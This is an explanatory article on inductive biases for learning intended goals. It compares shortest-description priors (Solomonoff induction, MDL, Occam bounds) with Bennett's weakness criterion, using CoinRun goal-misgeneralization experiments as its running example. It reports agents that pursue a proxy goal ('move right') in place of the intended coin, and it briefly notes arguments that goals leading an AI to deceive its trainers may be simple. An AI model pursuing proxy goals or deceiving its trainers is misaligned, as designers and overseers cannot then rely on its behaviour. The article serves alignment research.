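# Weakness versus simplicity as inductive biases for learning intended goals

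## When several goals fit the same examples

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over others that fit its examples equally well. A hypothesis is a rule or goal that the learner might infer. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4 and 8 may guess that 16 comes next (doubling) or 14 (adding 2, then 4, then 6), and both rules fit the three numbers. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" besides strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins, who quote him in a 1995 survey, distinguish representational bias, which limits the hypotheses a learner can represent, from procedural bias, which governs how it searches among them.

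A long tradition favours the hypothesis with the shortest description. Description length measures simplicity by counting the symbols or bits needed to state a hypothesis in a fixed language. Since 2023, Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University has argued for choosing the weakest hypothesis instead. A hypothesis's weakness is the size of its extension, the set of all outcomes it permits, so the weakest hypothesis rules out the least. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) states the rule as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." The shortest hypothesis is not always the weakest. Bennett gives the example "all things are blue crabs", which is short but rules out nearly everything, whereas a long and complicated statement may rule out nothing.

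The choice of bias has practical consequences when a system must infer a goal. A designer may train a system on situations in which some other goal, called a proxy goal, earns the same score as the intended one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave an early illustration. An agent is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, but every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to either. If it heads skilfully for the red objects, its capabilities have carried over to the new maze but its objective has not. This was a thought experiment, and researchers first showed the effect in a trained system two years later.

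### The coin at the end of the level

The demonstration used CoinRun, a simple platform game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test whether agents can play levels they have not seen before. A program generates the levels. In each one, the character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles between them. The agent gets a reward only for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

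Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that makes a neural network more likely to repeat whatever led to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which always stood at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies, cleared obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

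It is hard to say how often the agent ignored the coin, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the agent's path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment at the same scale and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would pick up an invisible coin by accident, and found that their agents got the coin somewhat more often than that. The coin may therefore still have attracted the agents slightly, but it was plainly not what they were running towards.

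"The end of the level" describes the agents' goal only loosely, since they might have been moving right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the estimates from the agent's critic, the component that predicts future reward, peaked at the wall, before the agent had passed it. The presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. Training with a single reward had therefore produced a "move right" goal in the component that chooses actions and a "be at the wall" goal in the critic.

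The effect's name comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), and Langosco and colleagues adopted it in place of their own "objective robustness failure". Under the paper's definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal when, in a new situation, it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal. An agent that fell into the first pit once the coin moved would instead show a failure of capability, which is a more ordinary and usually less dangerous problem. The definition also excludes specification gaming, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing and the system does it. In CoinRun, every piece of feedback was correct, because the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, but the feedback was incomplete.

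Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal test of the same idea. They compare two explanations of an agent's path: that it comes from a policy pursuing some reward function, or that it comes from a "device", a fixed table of reactions with no goal. If the reward is low and the goal-seeking explanation makes the path more probable, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. They tried the test on paths they generated by hand in a small grid world. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.0674 for a mostly random path, which imitated an agent that had memorised one route and lost it. They acknowledge that the computation becomes intractable in anything much larger than a grid, so the evidence for CoinRun is still limited to the agents' behavior.

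### Why full marks in training do not settle the goal

More training or better scores on the CoinRun training levels could not have fixed the problem, because "get the coin" and "get to the end" lead to the same behaviour on every one of them. An agent with a perfect score may have either goal.

The same trouble can persist when a few training levels do separate the goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a result to this effect. Put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels on which pursuing the proxy goal can cost the agent something under the true goal. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these, so its average loss is at most α. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. It stops somewhere within a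 tolerance ε of the best possible score. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy-seeking agent is among those that training might return. (Their remedy is to train against the situations in which the agent would fall furthest short.)

The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible but does not give its probability, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they do not model inductive bias. In practice, a small α can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, their agents became much better at pursuing it. That helps a designer who already knows which proxy to worry about and can build levels that expose it.

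When several goals fit the training examples equally well, the inductive bias of the network and its training algorithm determines which one the network learns. Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization: training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy must track the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both, so they argue that the outcome "depends mostly" on inductive bias. They expect networks to favour proxies that use simpler features or that give reward more often along the way. Armstrong and colleagues write more bluntly that the AI selects the simplest goal compatible with the data. If that is right, simplicity explains the failure in CoinRun. But neither group measured the description length of "move right" or "get the coin", and it is not obvious which is shorter.

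Experiments on visual features give some reason for caution about any quick rule. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem, following colour over shape, in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded those where the red line blocked the way. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger study, with 108 agents in its main analysis and 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape usually counted for more than colour. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Preferences also depended on training history, since agents trained on one goal and then another kept some attraction to the features of the first. Both groups trained convolutional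 networks, the standard kind for images, with the same learning algorithm, so a preference for colour or shape is evidently not a fixed property of such systems.

### Four goals for one coin

A simplified version of CoinRun clearly shows how the biases differ. A finished level is judged only by whether the agent reached the coin and whether it reached the end, so there are four possible outcomes: both, coin only, end only, and neither. The training examples show that "both" succeeds and "neither" fails, but they never include the other two outcomes.

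In this setting, a goal is a choice of which outcomes count as success. Four outcomes give sixteen possible goals. Four of these goals fit the training examples, because each of the two unseen outcomes could count as either success or failure.

| Goal | Outcomes it permits | Weakness | Symbols needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin | both, coin only | 2 | 1 |
| end | both, end only | 2 | 1 |
| coin or end | both, coin only, end only | 3 | 3 |
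| coin and end | both | 1 | 3 |

The intended goal is "coin". A learner that maximises weakness picks "coin or end", which permits three outcomes. (The table counts outcomes, whereas Bennett's formal definition counts statements in a logical language.) A learner that maximises specificity picks "coin and end", which permits only the success it has already seen. A learner that minimises description length cannot choose between "coin" and "end", because each is one symbol long. Without the failed example, eight goals would fit, and the weakest would permit everything, including dying in the first pit.

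"Coin" and "end" are equally simple only if the language has one word for each. A learner's vocabulary is the finite set of basic distinctions in which it can state hypotheses. Suppose the vocabulary covers positions and colours but has no word for coins. Then "end" might still be one symbol, "rightmost", while "coin" becomes something like "round and yellow and small", and the shortest goal is the wrong one. If the vocabulary had objects but no positions, "coin" would be shorter.

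Whether any of these picks is good depends on what counts as success. In Bennett's terms, the observed examples form a child task, and the larger task they come from, which includes the two unseen outcomes, is the parent task. A hypothesis is compatible with the intended goal if it permits every wanted outcome, and exactly correct if it also permits no unwanted ones. "Coin or end" is compatible because it permits both outcomes in which the agent gets the coin, but it is not exactly correct because it also permits "end only", the outcome that made CoinRun famous. "Coin and end" permits no unwanted outcome, but it rejects "coin only", which would have satisfied the designer. "End" makes both mistakes, since it permits "end only" and rejects "coin only". Of the four, only "coin" is exactly correct.

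That scoring depends on a stipulation about which goal the designer intended. A designer who cared about finishing levels and used the coin only as a marker would have produced the same training record but would want "end". One who was happy with either would want "coin or end". Judging a bias requires considering the whole range of goals that people might have had in mind, with some estimate of how likely each is, and the coin example alone cannot provide that.

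The toy version also leaves out two features of the real game. Touching the coin ends a real level, so an agent that takes a coin halfway along cannot go on to the end. The word "end" also covers at least two goals that training did not separate, as the permeable wall showed.

Bennett separates learning a goal from acting on it. The learner first settles on a hypothesis, then, in each situation, selects one decision from those that both the situation and the hypothesis allow. The goal "coin or end" allows several outcomes, so the agent's behaviour also depends on a second rule for choosing among them. If the coin is on a high ledge away from the path, an agent that holds this goal and also minimises effort will run straight to the end, exactly as an agent with the goal "end" would. If the second rule instead prefers outcomes that satisfy as many of the four candidate goals as possible, the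 agent will try to reach both the coin and the end, which satisfies all four. An agent with the goal "coin and end" would do the same wherever the level allowed it. On a level where no route led to both, it would have no permitted outcome to aim for, even with the coin within reach.

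## The case for the shortest description

The coin example gave us no way to work out how likely each goal is. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to assign such likelihoods. His method gives everything a computer program can generate a prior probability, meaning a probability assigned before seeing any examples. Things that shorter programs can generate get higher prior probabilities.

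### Every program, weighted by its length

In Solomonoff's scheme, programs are strings of 0s and 1s that run on a universal computer, one that can run any program. The programs are prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another, so none needs an end marker. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the prior probability of a sequence as a sum, to which every program whose output begins with that sequence contributes 2^(−length). A 10-bit program adds 1/1,024, and an 11-bit program adds half as much. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights.

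*Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) derives the rule that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. It pads every program with arbitrary extra bits until all have the same length n. A program of t bits then has 2^(n−t) padded versions, so a program one bit shorter has twice as many. If every padded string is equally likely to be picked, a given short program is more likely to come up than a given long one. A variant in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) counts only the shortest program for each sequence, whose length is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The two weightings agree to within a constant factor.

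The four goals of the simplified coin game illustrate the calculation. Suppose the language has five words, "coin", "end", "and", "or" and "not", at three bits each, and puts "and" or "or" before the two things it joins, so that no formula is the beginning of another. Counting only the shortest formula for each goal, "coin" and "end" take three bits each and have a weight of 1/8, while "coin or end" and "coin and end" take nine bits each and have a weight of 1/512. Once the training examples have eliminated all the other goals, "coin" and "end" each have about 49% of the probability, and the two longer goals have less than 1% each. The prior nearly rules out the longer goals but leaves "coin" and "end" tied.

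Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend this kind of prior as a complete theory of learning from evidence. They give every hypothesis some weight, following Epicurus, and give simpler ones more, following Occam. Their central guarantee limits prediction error. If a fixed rule generates a sequence, the probabilities that the learner gives to wrong answers, added up over all steps, total at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true rule. For a rule with weight 2^(−100), this limit is about 69, so the probability given to wrong answers must eventually approach zero. The guarantee holds for any prior that gives the true rule some weight. Solomonoff's prior has the advantage of giving some weight to every rule that a program can compute, and the shorter the true rule, the lower this limit.

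Their other main argument is that Solomonoff's prior lets a learner become confident in exact rules. If a learner starts by treating every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely, the probability that all ravens are black stays at zero however many black ravens it sees, because a continuous distribution gives any single value zero probability. If the learner instead puts half of its initial belief on the exact rule, 100 black ravens raise that belief to about 99%. But then someone has to decide which exact values get extra weight. Solomonoff's prior gives every computable proportion a positive weight, and gives the simple ones the most. An instruction such as "never delete the backups" is also an exact rule, so a learner of goals faces the same problem.

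No program can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, although programs can approximate it ever more closely. The prior also depends on the choice of universal computer, but only up to a constant, which a later section examines. A related method that is practical to use is the principle of minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. An MDL learner adds the length of each hypothesis to the length of the data encoded using it, and picks the hypothesis with the smallest total. For example, a one-line program can describe a thousand 9s in a row, but no hypothesis about a thousand random digits shortens them by more than its own length.

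The learner also needs a code for the hypotheses. Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows how to build one even for an infinite list, by numbering the candidates and using 2 log k + 1 bits to name the k-th. The first candidate then takes one bit and the thousandth about 21. Somebody has to choose the numbering, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) states that this kind of choice in effect sets the inductive bias. When a hypothesis must fit every example perfectly, as with the four goals, the data add nothing to the total length, so MDL picks the shortest hypothesis that fits.

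### Why a short hypothesis seldom fits by luck

At most 2^k hypotheses have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so short hypotheses are scarce. A hypothesis that is wrong in 10% of cases will get 100 random cases right with probability 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. If a learner can choose from 1,024 such hypotheses, the most that ten bits can describe, the chance that at least one fits all 100 cases is under 3%. With twenty bits, the learner has about a million to choose from, and about 28 of them will fit by luck. A hypothesis that passes 100 tests is therefore probably close to the truth if its description is ten bits long, but may just have been lucky if it is twenty.

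The Occam bound makes this precise. Chenxiao Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the standard proof in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. Suppose m examples are drawn independently from one source, and let a hypothesis's error be the probability that it is wrong about a new example from that source. Let L be the hypothesis's length in bits, and let δ be the largest acceptable probability that the guarantee fails.

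1. A hypothesis with error p gets one random example right with probability 1 − p, and all m right with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm).
2. Give each hypothesis its own threshold, ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. If its error exceeds ε, its chance of fitting all m examples is at most e^(−εm), which equals δ × 2^(−L).
3. Add up these chances over all hypotheses. In any prefix-free code the terms 2^(−L) sum to at most 1, a fact known as the Kraft inequality, so the total is at most δ.
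4. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, no hypothesis both fits every example and exceeds its threshold. Any hypothesis that fits has error at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

For a 100-bit hypothesis, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is (69.3 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 7.2%. For a 200-bit hypothesis that fits the same examples, the bound is 14.2%. Requiring more confidence has a much smaller effect, since cutting δ to 0.001 raises the first figure only to 7.6%. The bound covers all hypotheses at once, so it holds however the learner searched for the one it chose. The shortest hypothesis that fits has the best guarantee, and it can't be longer than the true rule, because the true rule also fits.

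With 1,000 examples, the bound exceeds 100%, and so guarantees nothing, once the description is longer than about 1,440 bits. A network with ten million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 160 million bits, so applying the bound directly would require more than 110 million examples to guarantee anything. Researchers therefore still debate whether this reasoning explains why large networks generalise, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* They estimate a network's complexity from its training run rather than from the size of its stored parameters. They encode the training labels block by block, each time using a network trained only on the earlier blocks, and count the extra bits this takes compared with using the final network. On two standard image datasets, the correlations between this count and the gap between training and test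 performance were above 0.9.

### Any prior fixed in advance will do

The proof also works when L is not a length, because its third step requires only weights that sum to at most 1 and are fixed before the examples are seen. For a hypothesis with prior weight w, the bound is (ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ))/m, and description length is one way to choose w.

Goals can also be weighted by weakness. Suppose each of the sixteen possible goals in the coin game has a weight of 2 to the power of its weakness. The weights add up to 81. "Coin or end" permits three outcomes, so it gets 8/81 of the total, which is equivalent to a description of 3.3 bits. "Coin" is equivalent to 4.3 bits and "coin and end" to 5.3. Among the goals that fit the training examples, the weakest now has the tightest guarantee, for the same reason that the shortest did before.

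The weights must be fixed before the data are seen, because a learner could otherwise find a complicated hypothesis that fits the data and give it a one-bit name. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, discusses a version of this trick and attributes its apparent force to a misunderstanding of what such guarantees are. He also stresses that the theory gives no reason to prefer one set of weights over another, since each choice brings its own guarantees. A preference tightens the guarantee for the favoured hypotheses and loosens it for the rest. For example, someone who divides a family of curves into straight lines and everything else, and gives each group half the weight, gets a tighter guarantee if the best curve is a line and a slightly looser one if it is not.

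Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, observes that the proof works because the learner chooses from a small set, and that a small set of verbose rules would work just as well. He considers a prior that favours simple theories circular, because the same approach could justify any bias. In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses and, he argued, learns just as efficiently.

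Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that no such algorithm is well defined. Descriptions can grow without limit, so there may be no most complex hypothesis to start from. A small set is also useless unless it contains a hypothesis that fits. A learner that orders hypotheses by length can start with the shortest and admit longer ones until it reaches the right one, without knowing anything about the answer beforehand. They call this advantage pragmatic and accept that any other discrete quantity with a natural lower limit could be used instead of length. The number of outcomes that a goal rules out is such a quantity, since it starts at zero. A learner that tries goals in increasing order of this number will choose the weakest goal that fits.

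Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity, but by this he means limiting the flexibility of the whole set of hypotheses a learner considers, rather than favoring short descriptions. Without such a limit, the learner has no guarantee. He measures flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that hypotheses in the set can label in every possible way. A set with a short description can still be very flexible. Sine curves with one adjustable number have a very short formula, but their VC dimension is infinite, because some setting of that number will separate suitably chosen cases in any given way, however many cases there are.

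The mathematics supports having some prior and sticking to it, but it does not show that short hypotheses are more likely to be true. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no learner does better than guessing when performance is averaged equally over every possible target, so the case for preferring short hypotheses has to rest on what the targets are like.

### When the test cases come from somewhere else

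The bound also assumes that test cases come from the same source as the examples. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) illustrates this assumption with medical records. A rule learned from one hospital's patients may carry over to that hospital's next patients, but the guarantee does not extend to people in high-altitude cities, who have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level.

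Goal misgeneralization falls outside the guarantee in the same way. Suppose a learner in the coin game has a 100-bit goal that fits 100,000 training levels. The bound puts its error on new levels of the same kind below 0.1%, whether the goal is "coin" or "end". Once the designer moves the coin, the bound no longer applies to either goal.

In a September 2026 paper, Chenxiao Yang and colleagues study what an MDL learner does in this situation. Their test problems are nested calculations, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), in arithmetic that keeps only the last digit. The training data are step-by-step records of such calculations. The researchers compare two learners with the same basic six-layer network design. The chain-of-thought model reads the whole record at every step. The recursive model reads only the sub-problem it is working on and passes only the answer back to the larger problem.

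On new problems of the same kind as the training problems, the recursive and chain-of-thought models end up about equally good, though the chain-of-thought model needs more data to get there. Chenxiao Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought model can imitate any recursive one with a description longer by roughly a constant factor. The Occam bound grows only in proportion to that length, so reading more should harm generalization only a little.

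The extra material can cause errors outside the training range. A shortcut here is a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input and has a shorter description. Suppose the intended rule accepts a block of 0s followed by an equal number of 1s, and the training strings have at most four symbols. The list "01 or 0011" fits all of them and can be shorter than a rule that compares the two blocks. If it is shorter, an MDL learner would choose the list and reject 000111, which the intended rule accepts.

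Their main theorem concerns sub-problems whose answers depend on nothing outside them. Suppose a rule that reads the whole record fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the sub-problem. That rule must get at least one training sub-problem wrong when that sub-problem appears by itself. Otherwise it would itself be a fitting rule that needs only the sub-problem, contradicting the assumption that it is shorter than all such rules.

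The experiments show failures of this kind on a large scale. After training on records of up to 595 tokens (words and symbols), both models were almost perfect within that range. On records one and a half to two times as long, the recursive model got 99.6% of answers right and the chain-of-thought model 14.2%. At more than five times the length, the recursive model got 76.4% right and the chain-of-thought model 9.7%.

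To find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned, the researchers built shortcuts into its training problems. In one test, an inner calculation returns a digit z, and the full problem is to take the last digit of z⁴ and add a second number. In training, the second number was always the one that made the answer equal z. If z is 3, for example, z⁴ ends in 1, the second number is 2, and the answer is 3. When the researchers drew new second numbers, the chain-of-thought model still copied z in 92.7% of cases and was right in 7.0%. The recursive model, which had no access to z at the final step, was right in 87.3%. Across six such tests, the chain-of-thought model scored at least 99.7% on problems like those in training and at most 14.7% when the shortcut no longer worked.

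The experiments used ordinary networks, and nobody measured how many bits either rule would take, so the results fit the theory but don't confirm that brevity was the cause. The remedy also requires someone to know which part of the input is irrelevant and hide it, and the guarantee then covers only sub-problems that appeared in training. CoinRun's designers would have had to suspect that the end of the level was a proxy, and then hide the level's layout, which the agent needs in order to play.

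### Short goals and shorter proxies

If the argument for short descriptions depends on what is being learned, goals may suit it well, because people usually ask for things in a few words, such as "get the coin" or "sort the files by date". Nobody asks for the coin on odd-numbered levels and the far wall on even-numbered ones, although that goal fits the CoinRun training record perfectly. Contrived goals like this vastly outnumber natural ones, and a preference for short descriptions rules out nearly all of the contrived ones.

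A few words are enough only because speaker and listener share so much knowledge. In terms of pixels, a coin is complicated to specify. Rathmanner and Hutter give the relevant measure, conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. If y already contains most of the information in x, that program can be very short. A learner with a good model of its world can therefore specify a goal briefly, by referring to a concept it already has. If its model distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object and event, ten bits are enough to pick one out, and twenty bits are enough for a million kinds. By the Occam bound with δ = 0.05, a ten-bit goal that fits 1,000 examples has an error of at most 1% on further examples of the same sort.

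The argument works best for single tasks. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves remark that having preferences at all implies "some inbuilt, possibly complex, reward function". Describing everything a person cares about may take more than a few bits, even for a listener with an excellent model.

A more serious difficulty is that the same model makes proxies brief as well. A learner that has the concept of a coin very likely has the concept of the end of a level, and pointing to either may cost the same ten bits. Some proxies will cost less. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concerns robots that act on instructions, in training data where an irrelevant visual cue tends to go with each task. The intended policy has to interpret the instruction, whereas the shortcut policy only has to react to the cue, which plausibly takes fewer bits. (Some writers on deceptive AI make a related argument, that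 many of the goals which would lead a system to deceive its trainers are simple ones.)

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), a theoretical and experimental study of reasoning in language models, finds that, in general, a learner can succeed on new kinds of input only if it penalizes shortcuts more heavily than the structured solution. A penalty on length meets this condition for the odd-and-even goal, which is longer than "coin" in any ordinary language. It fails when the proxy is shorter than the intended goal.

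In the coin game, with the vocabulary that has no word for coins, "end" is written as "rightmost" and "coin" as "round and yellow and small". At three bits a word, these descriptions take 3 and 15 bits. Weighting by length therefore favours the proxy, "end", by 2^12, or 4,096 to 1, and more levels with the coin at the end would not change that ratio.

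## The case for the least constraining hypothesis

A goal's weakness doesn't depend on the wording that gave "end" its advantage over "coin". Both goals permit two of the four outcomes, so they are equally weak. To support weakness as a general rule for learning, Bennett offers a formal system in which every hypothesis has both a length and a weakness, a proof that weakness is the better guide, and an experiment with binary arithmetic.

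In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) hoped to replace AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that predicts with Solomonoff's prior and chooses its actions accordingly. AIXI is therefore incomputable, and its performance depends on which universal computer it runs on. Bennett attributes this dependence to picturing the mind as software, separated from the world by an interpreter that someone has to choose. His own system has no interpreter, because the learner's language consists of facts about the states of the world. It also replaces numerical rewards and sequences of actions with a single decision, which may start a long process and is either good enough or not. A goal then amounts to a list of acceptable decisions, as it does in the coin game.

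### From states to goals

The system starts with a set of states. The coin game has four: coin and end, coin only, end only, and neither. A declarative program is a test that is either true or false in each state, so four states allow sixteen programs.

A vocabulary is a finite set of these programs. For Bennett it represents the learner's physical equipment (sensors, memory, circuits), which can make only so many distinctions. Suppose the vocabulary for the coin game has five programs:

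- "coin" is true if the agent got the coin.
- "end" is true if it reached the end.
- "coin or end" is true if it did at least one of these.
- "together" is true if it did both or neither.
- "apart" is true if it did exactly one.

A statement is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true at once. For example, {coin, apart} is a statement because both programs are true when the agent gets only the coin, but {together, apart} is not because no state makes both true. Putting programs in the same set works like "and". The system has no equivalent of "or", so "coin or end" needs its own program, which in this vocabulary is as short as "coin".

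A statement's completions are the statements that contain all of its programs, and possibly more. The extension of a statement l is the set of its completions, which Bennett writes as Z_l = {x ∈ L : l ⊆ x}, where L is the set of all statements. Weakness is the number of completions. Strictly, this count includes partial descriptions such as {coin, apart}, but Bennett lists only full descriptions in his small example below. The coin game also works best that way, because the partial description {together, coin} completes "coin" but not "end" and so would separate the two goals even on training levels. Each of the four states has one full description. "Coin" appears in the descriptions of "both" and "coin only", so its weakness is still 2, and the other goals also keep their earlier values.

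A task consists of situations, correct decisions and models. A situation is a statement describing the circumstances in which the learner has to decide. Its completions are the possible decisions, and the task specifies which of them are correct. If S is the set of situations and D the set of correct decisions, a model is any statement l for which Z_S ∩ Z_l = D. Within the task's situations, a model therefore permits every correct decision and no others.

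CoinRun's training levels have only one kind of situation, {together}, because the coin is always at the end. The possible outcomes are "both" and "neither", and only "both" is correct, so the four goals that fit the training examples are all models. Any other statement that fits has the same extension as one of these. The empty statement is not a model because it asserts nothing and so also permits "neither". Under this definition, a decision that was possible in a training situation but is missing from the list of correct ones counts as wrong, so the learner gets some negative information, although Bennett describes it as learning from positive examples only.

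Formally, a parent task has all of its child's situations and at least one more, and its correct decisions include all of the child's. If the designer wants the coin, the parent here has the situations {together} and {apart}, and its correct decisions are "both" and "coin only". A model of the child generalises if it is also a model of the parent. Induction, in Bennett's sense, means choosing whichever of the child's models scores highest on some measure and hoping that it generalises. He calls such a measure a proxy and compares two. The first is weakness. The second is one divided by the number of programs in the statement, so it favours short statements.

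### Why saying less is safer

Bennett's rule that explanations should be no more specific than necessary rests on the fact that a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If one statement implies another, the second is true in every case where the first is true, and perhaps in more. For example, "the agent gets the coin" is at least as probable as "the agent gets the coin and reaches the end", whatever the levels are like. Bennett's explanation is that we do not know which possibilities will come about, and a less specific statement contradicts fewer of them.

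This law applies to goals only indirectly, because a goal is not a prediction. It applies to the claim that a goal permits every outcome that will turn out to be wanted. If that claim is true of "coin", it is also true of "coin or end", which permits everything that "coin" permits. The weaker goal is therefore at least as likely to be compatible, in the sense used earlier, whatever anyone believes about what designers want.

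That argument applies to two goals only when one permits everything the other does. Suppose someone wants certain numbers between 1 and 100, and the learner knows only that 6 and 12 are among them. "Even numbers" permits 50 numbers and "multiples of 3" permits 33, but neither list contains the other. To prefer "even numbers" because it permits more numbers, the learner needs a further assumption about which numbers people are likely to want. Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally probable.

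### Counting the possible parents

In Proposition 1, Bennett uses a counting argument to prove that choosing the weakest model is sufficient to maximise the probability of generalising from child to parent.

1. Take all the decisions that fall outside the child's situations, and call their number N. In the coin game these are "coin only" and "end only", so N is 2.
2. Every model of the child permits exactly the same decisions inside the child's situations. If one model is weaker than another, the extra decisions it permits must all lie outside.
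3. The parent may count any selection of the outside decisions as correct. There are 2^N selections, so the coin game has four: neither of the two, "coin only", "end only", or both of them.
4. If a model permits n of the outside decisions, 2^n of those selections lie entirely within what it permits. Bennett counts these as the tasks to which the model generalises.
5. Since all tasks are equally probable, the probability of generalising is 2^n/2^N. It is highest for the weakest model.

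By this count, "coin or end" generalises with probability 4/4, "coin" and "end" with probability 2/4 each, and {coin, end} with probability 1/4. A later section tests whether step 4 agrees with the definition of generalising. Each extra outcome that a goal permits doubles its probability, much as each bit saved doubles a program's weight in Solomonoff's prior, and the preference can become just as extreme. Of the 98 undecided numbers in the number example, "even numbers" permits 48 and "multiples of 3" permits 31, so by this count "even numbers" is 2^17 (131,072) times as likely to generalise.

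According to Proposition 2, weakness is also necessary, meaning that a learner must rank hypotheses by weakness or some function of it to have the best chance of generalising. To fit the parent, a model must permit all of the parent's correct decisions, and therefore at least that many decisions in total. {coin, end} permits only one outcome, so it fails for any parent with two. Because the learner does not know how many correct decisions the parent has, Bennett concludes that the weakest model has the best chance of permitting enough.

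Bennett infers that no other proxy does at least as well as weakness on every combination of child and parent tasks and better on at least one. Another proxy may do better on some combinations, he argues, but it must then do worse over all tasks taken together.

The same count gives a prior before any examples arrive. A statement's probability of fitting an arbitrary task is 2 to the power of its weakness, divided by 2 to the power of the number of statements in the language. The previous section used these weights by weakness to tighten the Occam bound. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many statements, so a program can calculate this prior exactly, unlike Solomonoff's prior. When there is no evidence, the best hypothesis is the empty statement.

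### A short hypothesis that permits less

According to Proposition 3, minimising description length is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best chance of generalising. Given the first two propositions, Bennett can prove this with one case in which the shortest model is not the weakest. He builds it from eleven programs, labelled with letters, and six full descriptions. The child's situations are {a, b} and {e, b}, and three of the descriptions each complete one of these.

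| Full description | Possible in the child task | Correct | Contains z | Contains j and k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, j, k, z | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| e, b, c, d, k | yes | no | no | no |
| e, b, g, d, j, k, z | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a, f, c, d, j | no | – | no | no |
| a, f, c, h, j, k | no | – | no | yes |
| e, f, g, h, j, k | no | – | no | yes |

Bennett gives two models, {z} and {j, k}. Each picks out the two correct decisions from the three possible ones. {z} has length 1 and two completions, while {j, k} has length 2 and four completions. A learner that minimises length chooses {z}, and one that maximises weakness chooses {j, k}. (A later section recounts this example, because other models also fit.)

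The example shows that a short hypothesis can fail to be a weak one. The program z is true only in the two cases already known to be correct, so a hypothesis that requires z is short but allows only those cases. Similarly, a vocabulary might have a single word for "finished a level in which the coin was at the end". That word would fit the CoinRun training record in one symbol, but it would exclude every success on a level where the coin had been moved.

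### Learning to add and multiply

Bennett tested the two proxies on binary arithmetic. Each item was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer. Four bits can hold two numbers from 0 to 3, so 2 + 3 = 5 could appear as 10110101. The sixteen correct strings for an operation, one for each possible input, formed the parent task. To create the situations, the program removed one bit, in the same position, from every string. The learner had to find a rule it could use to restore the complete strings.

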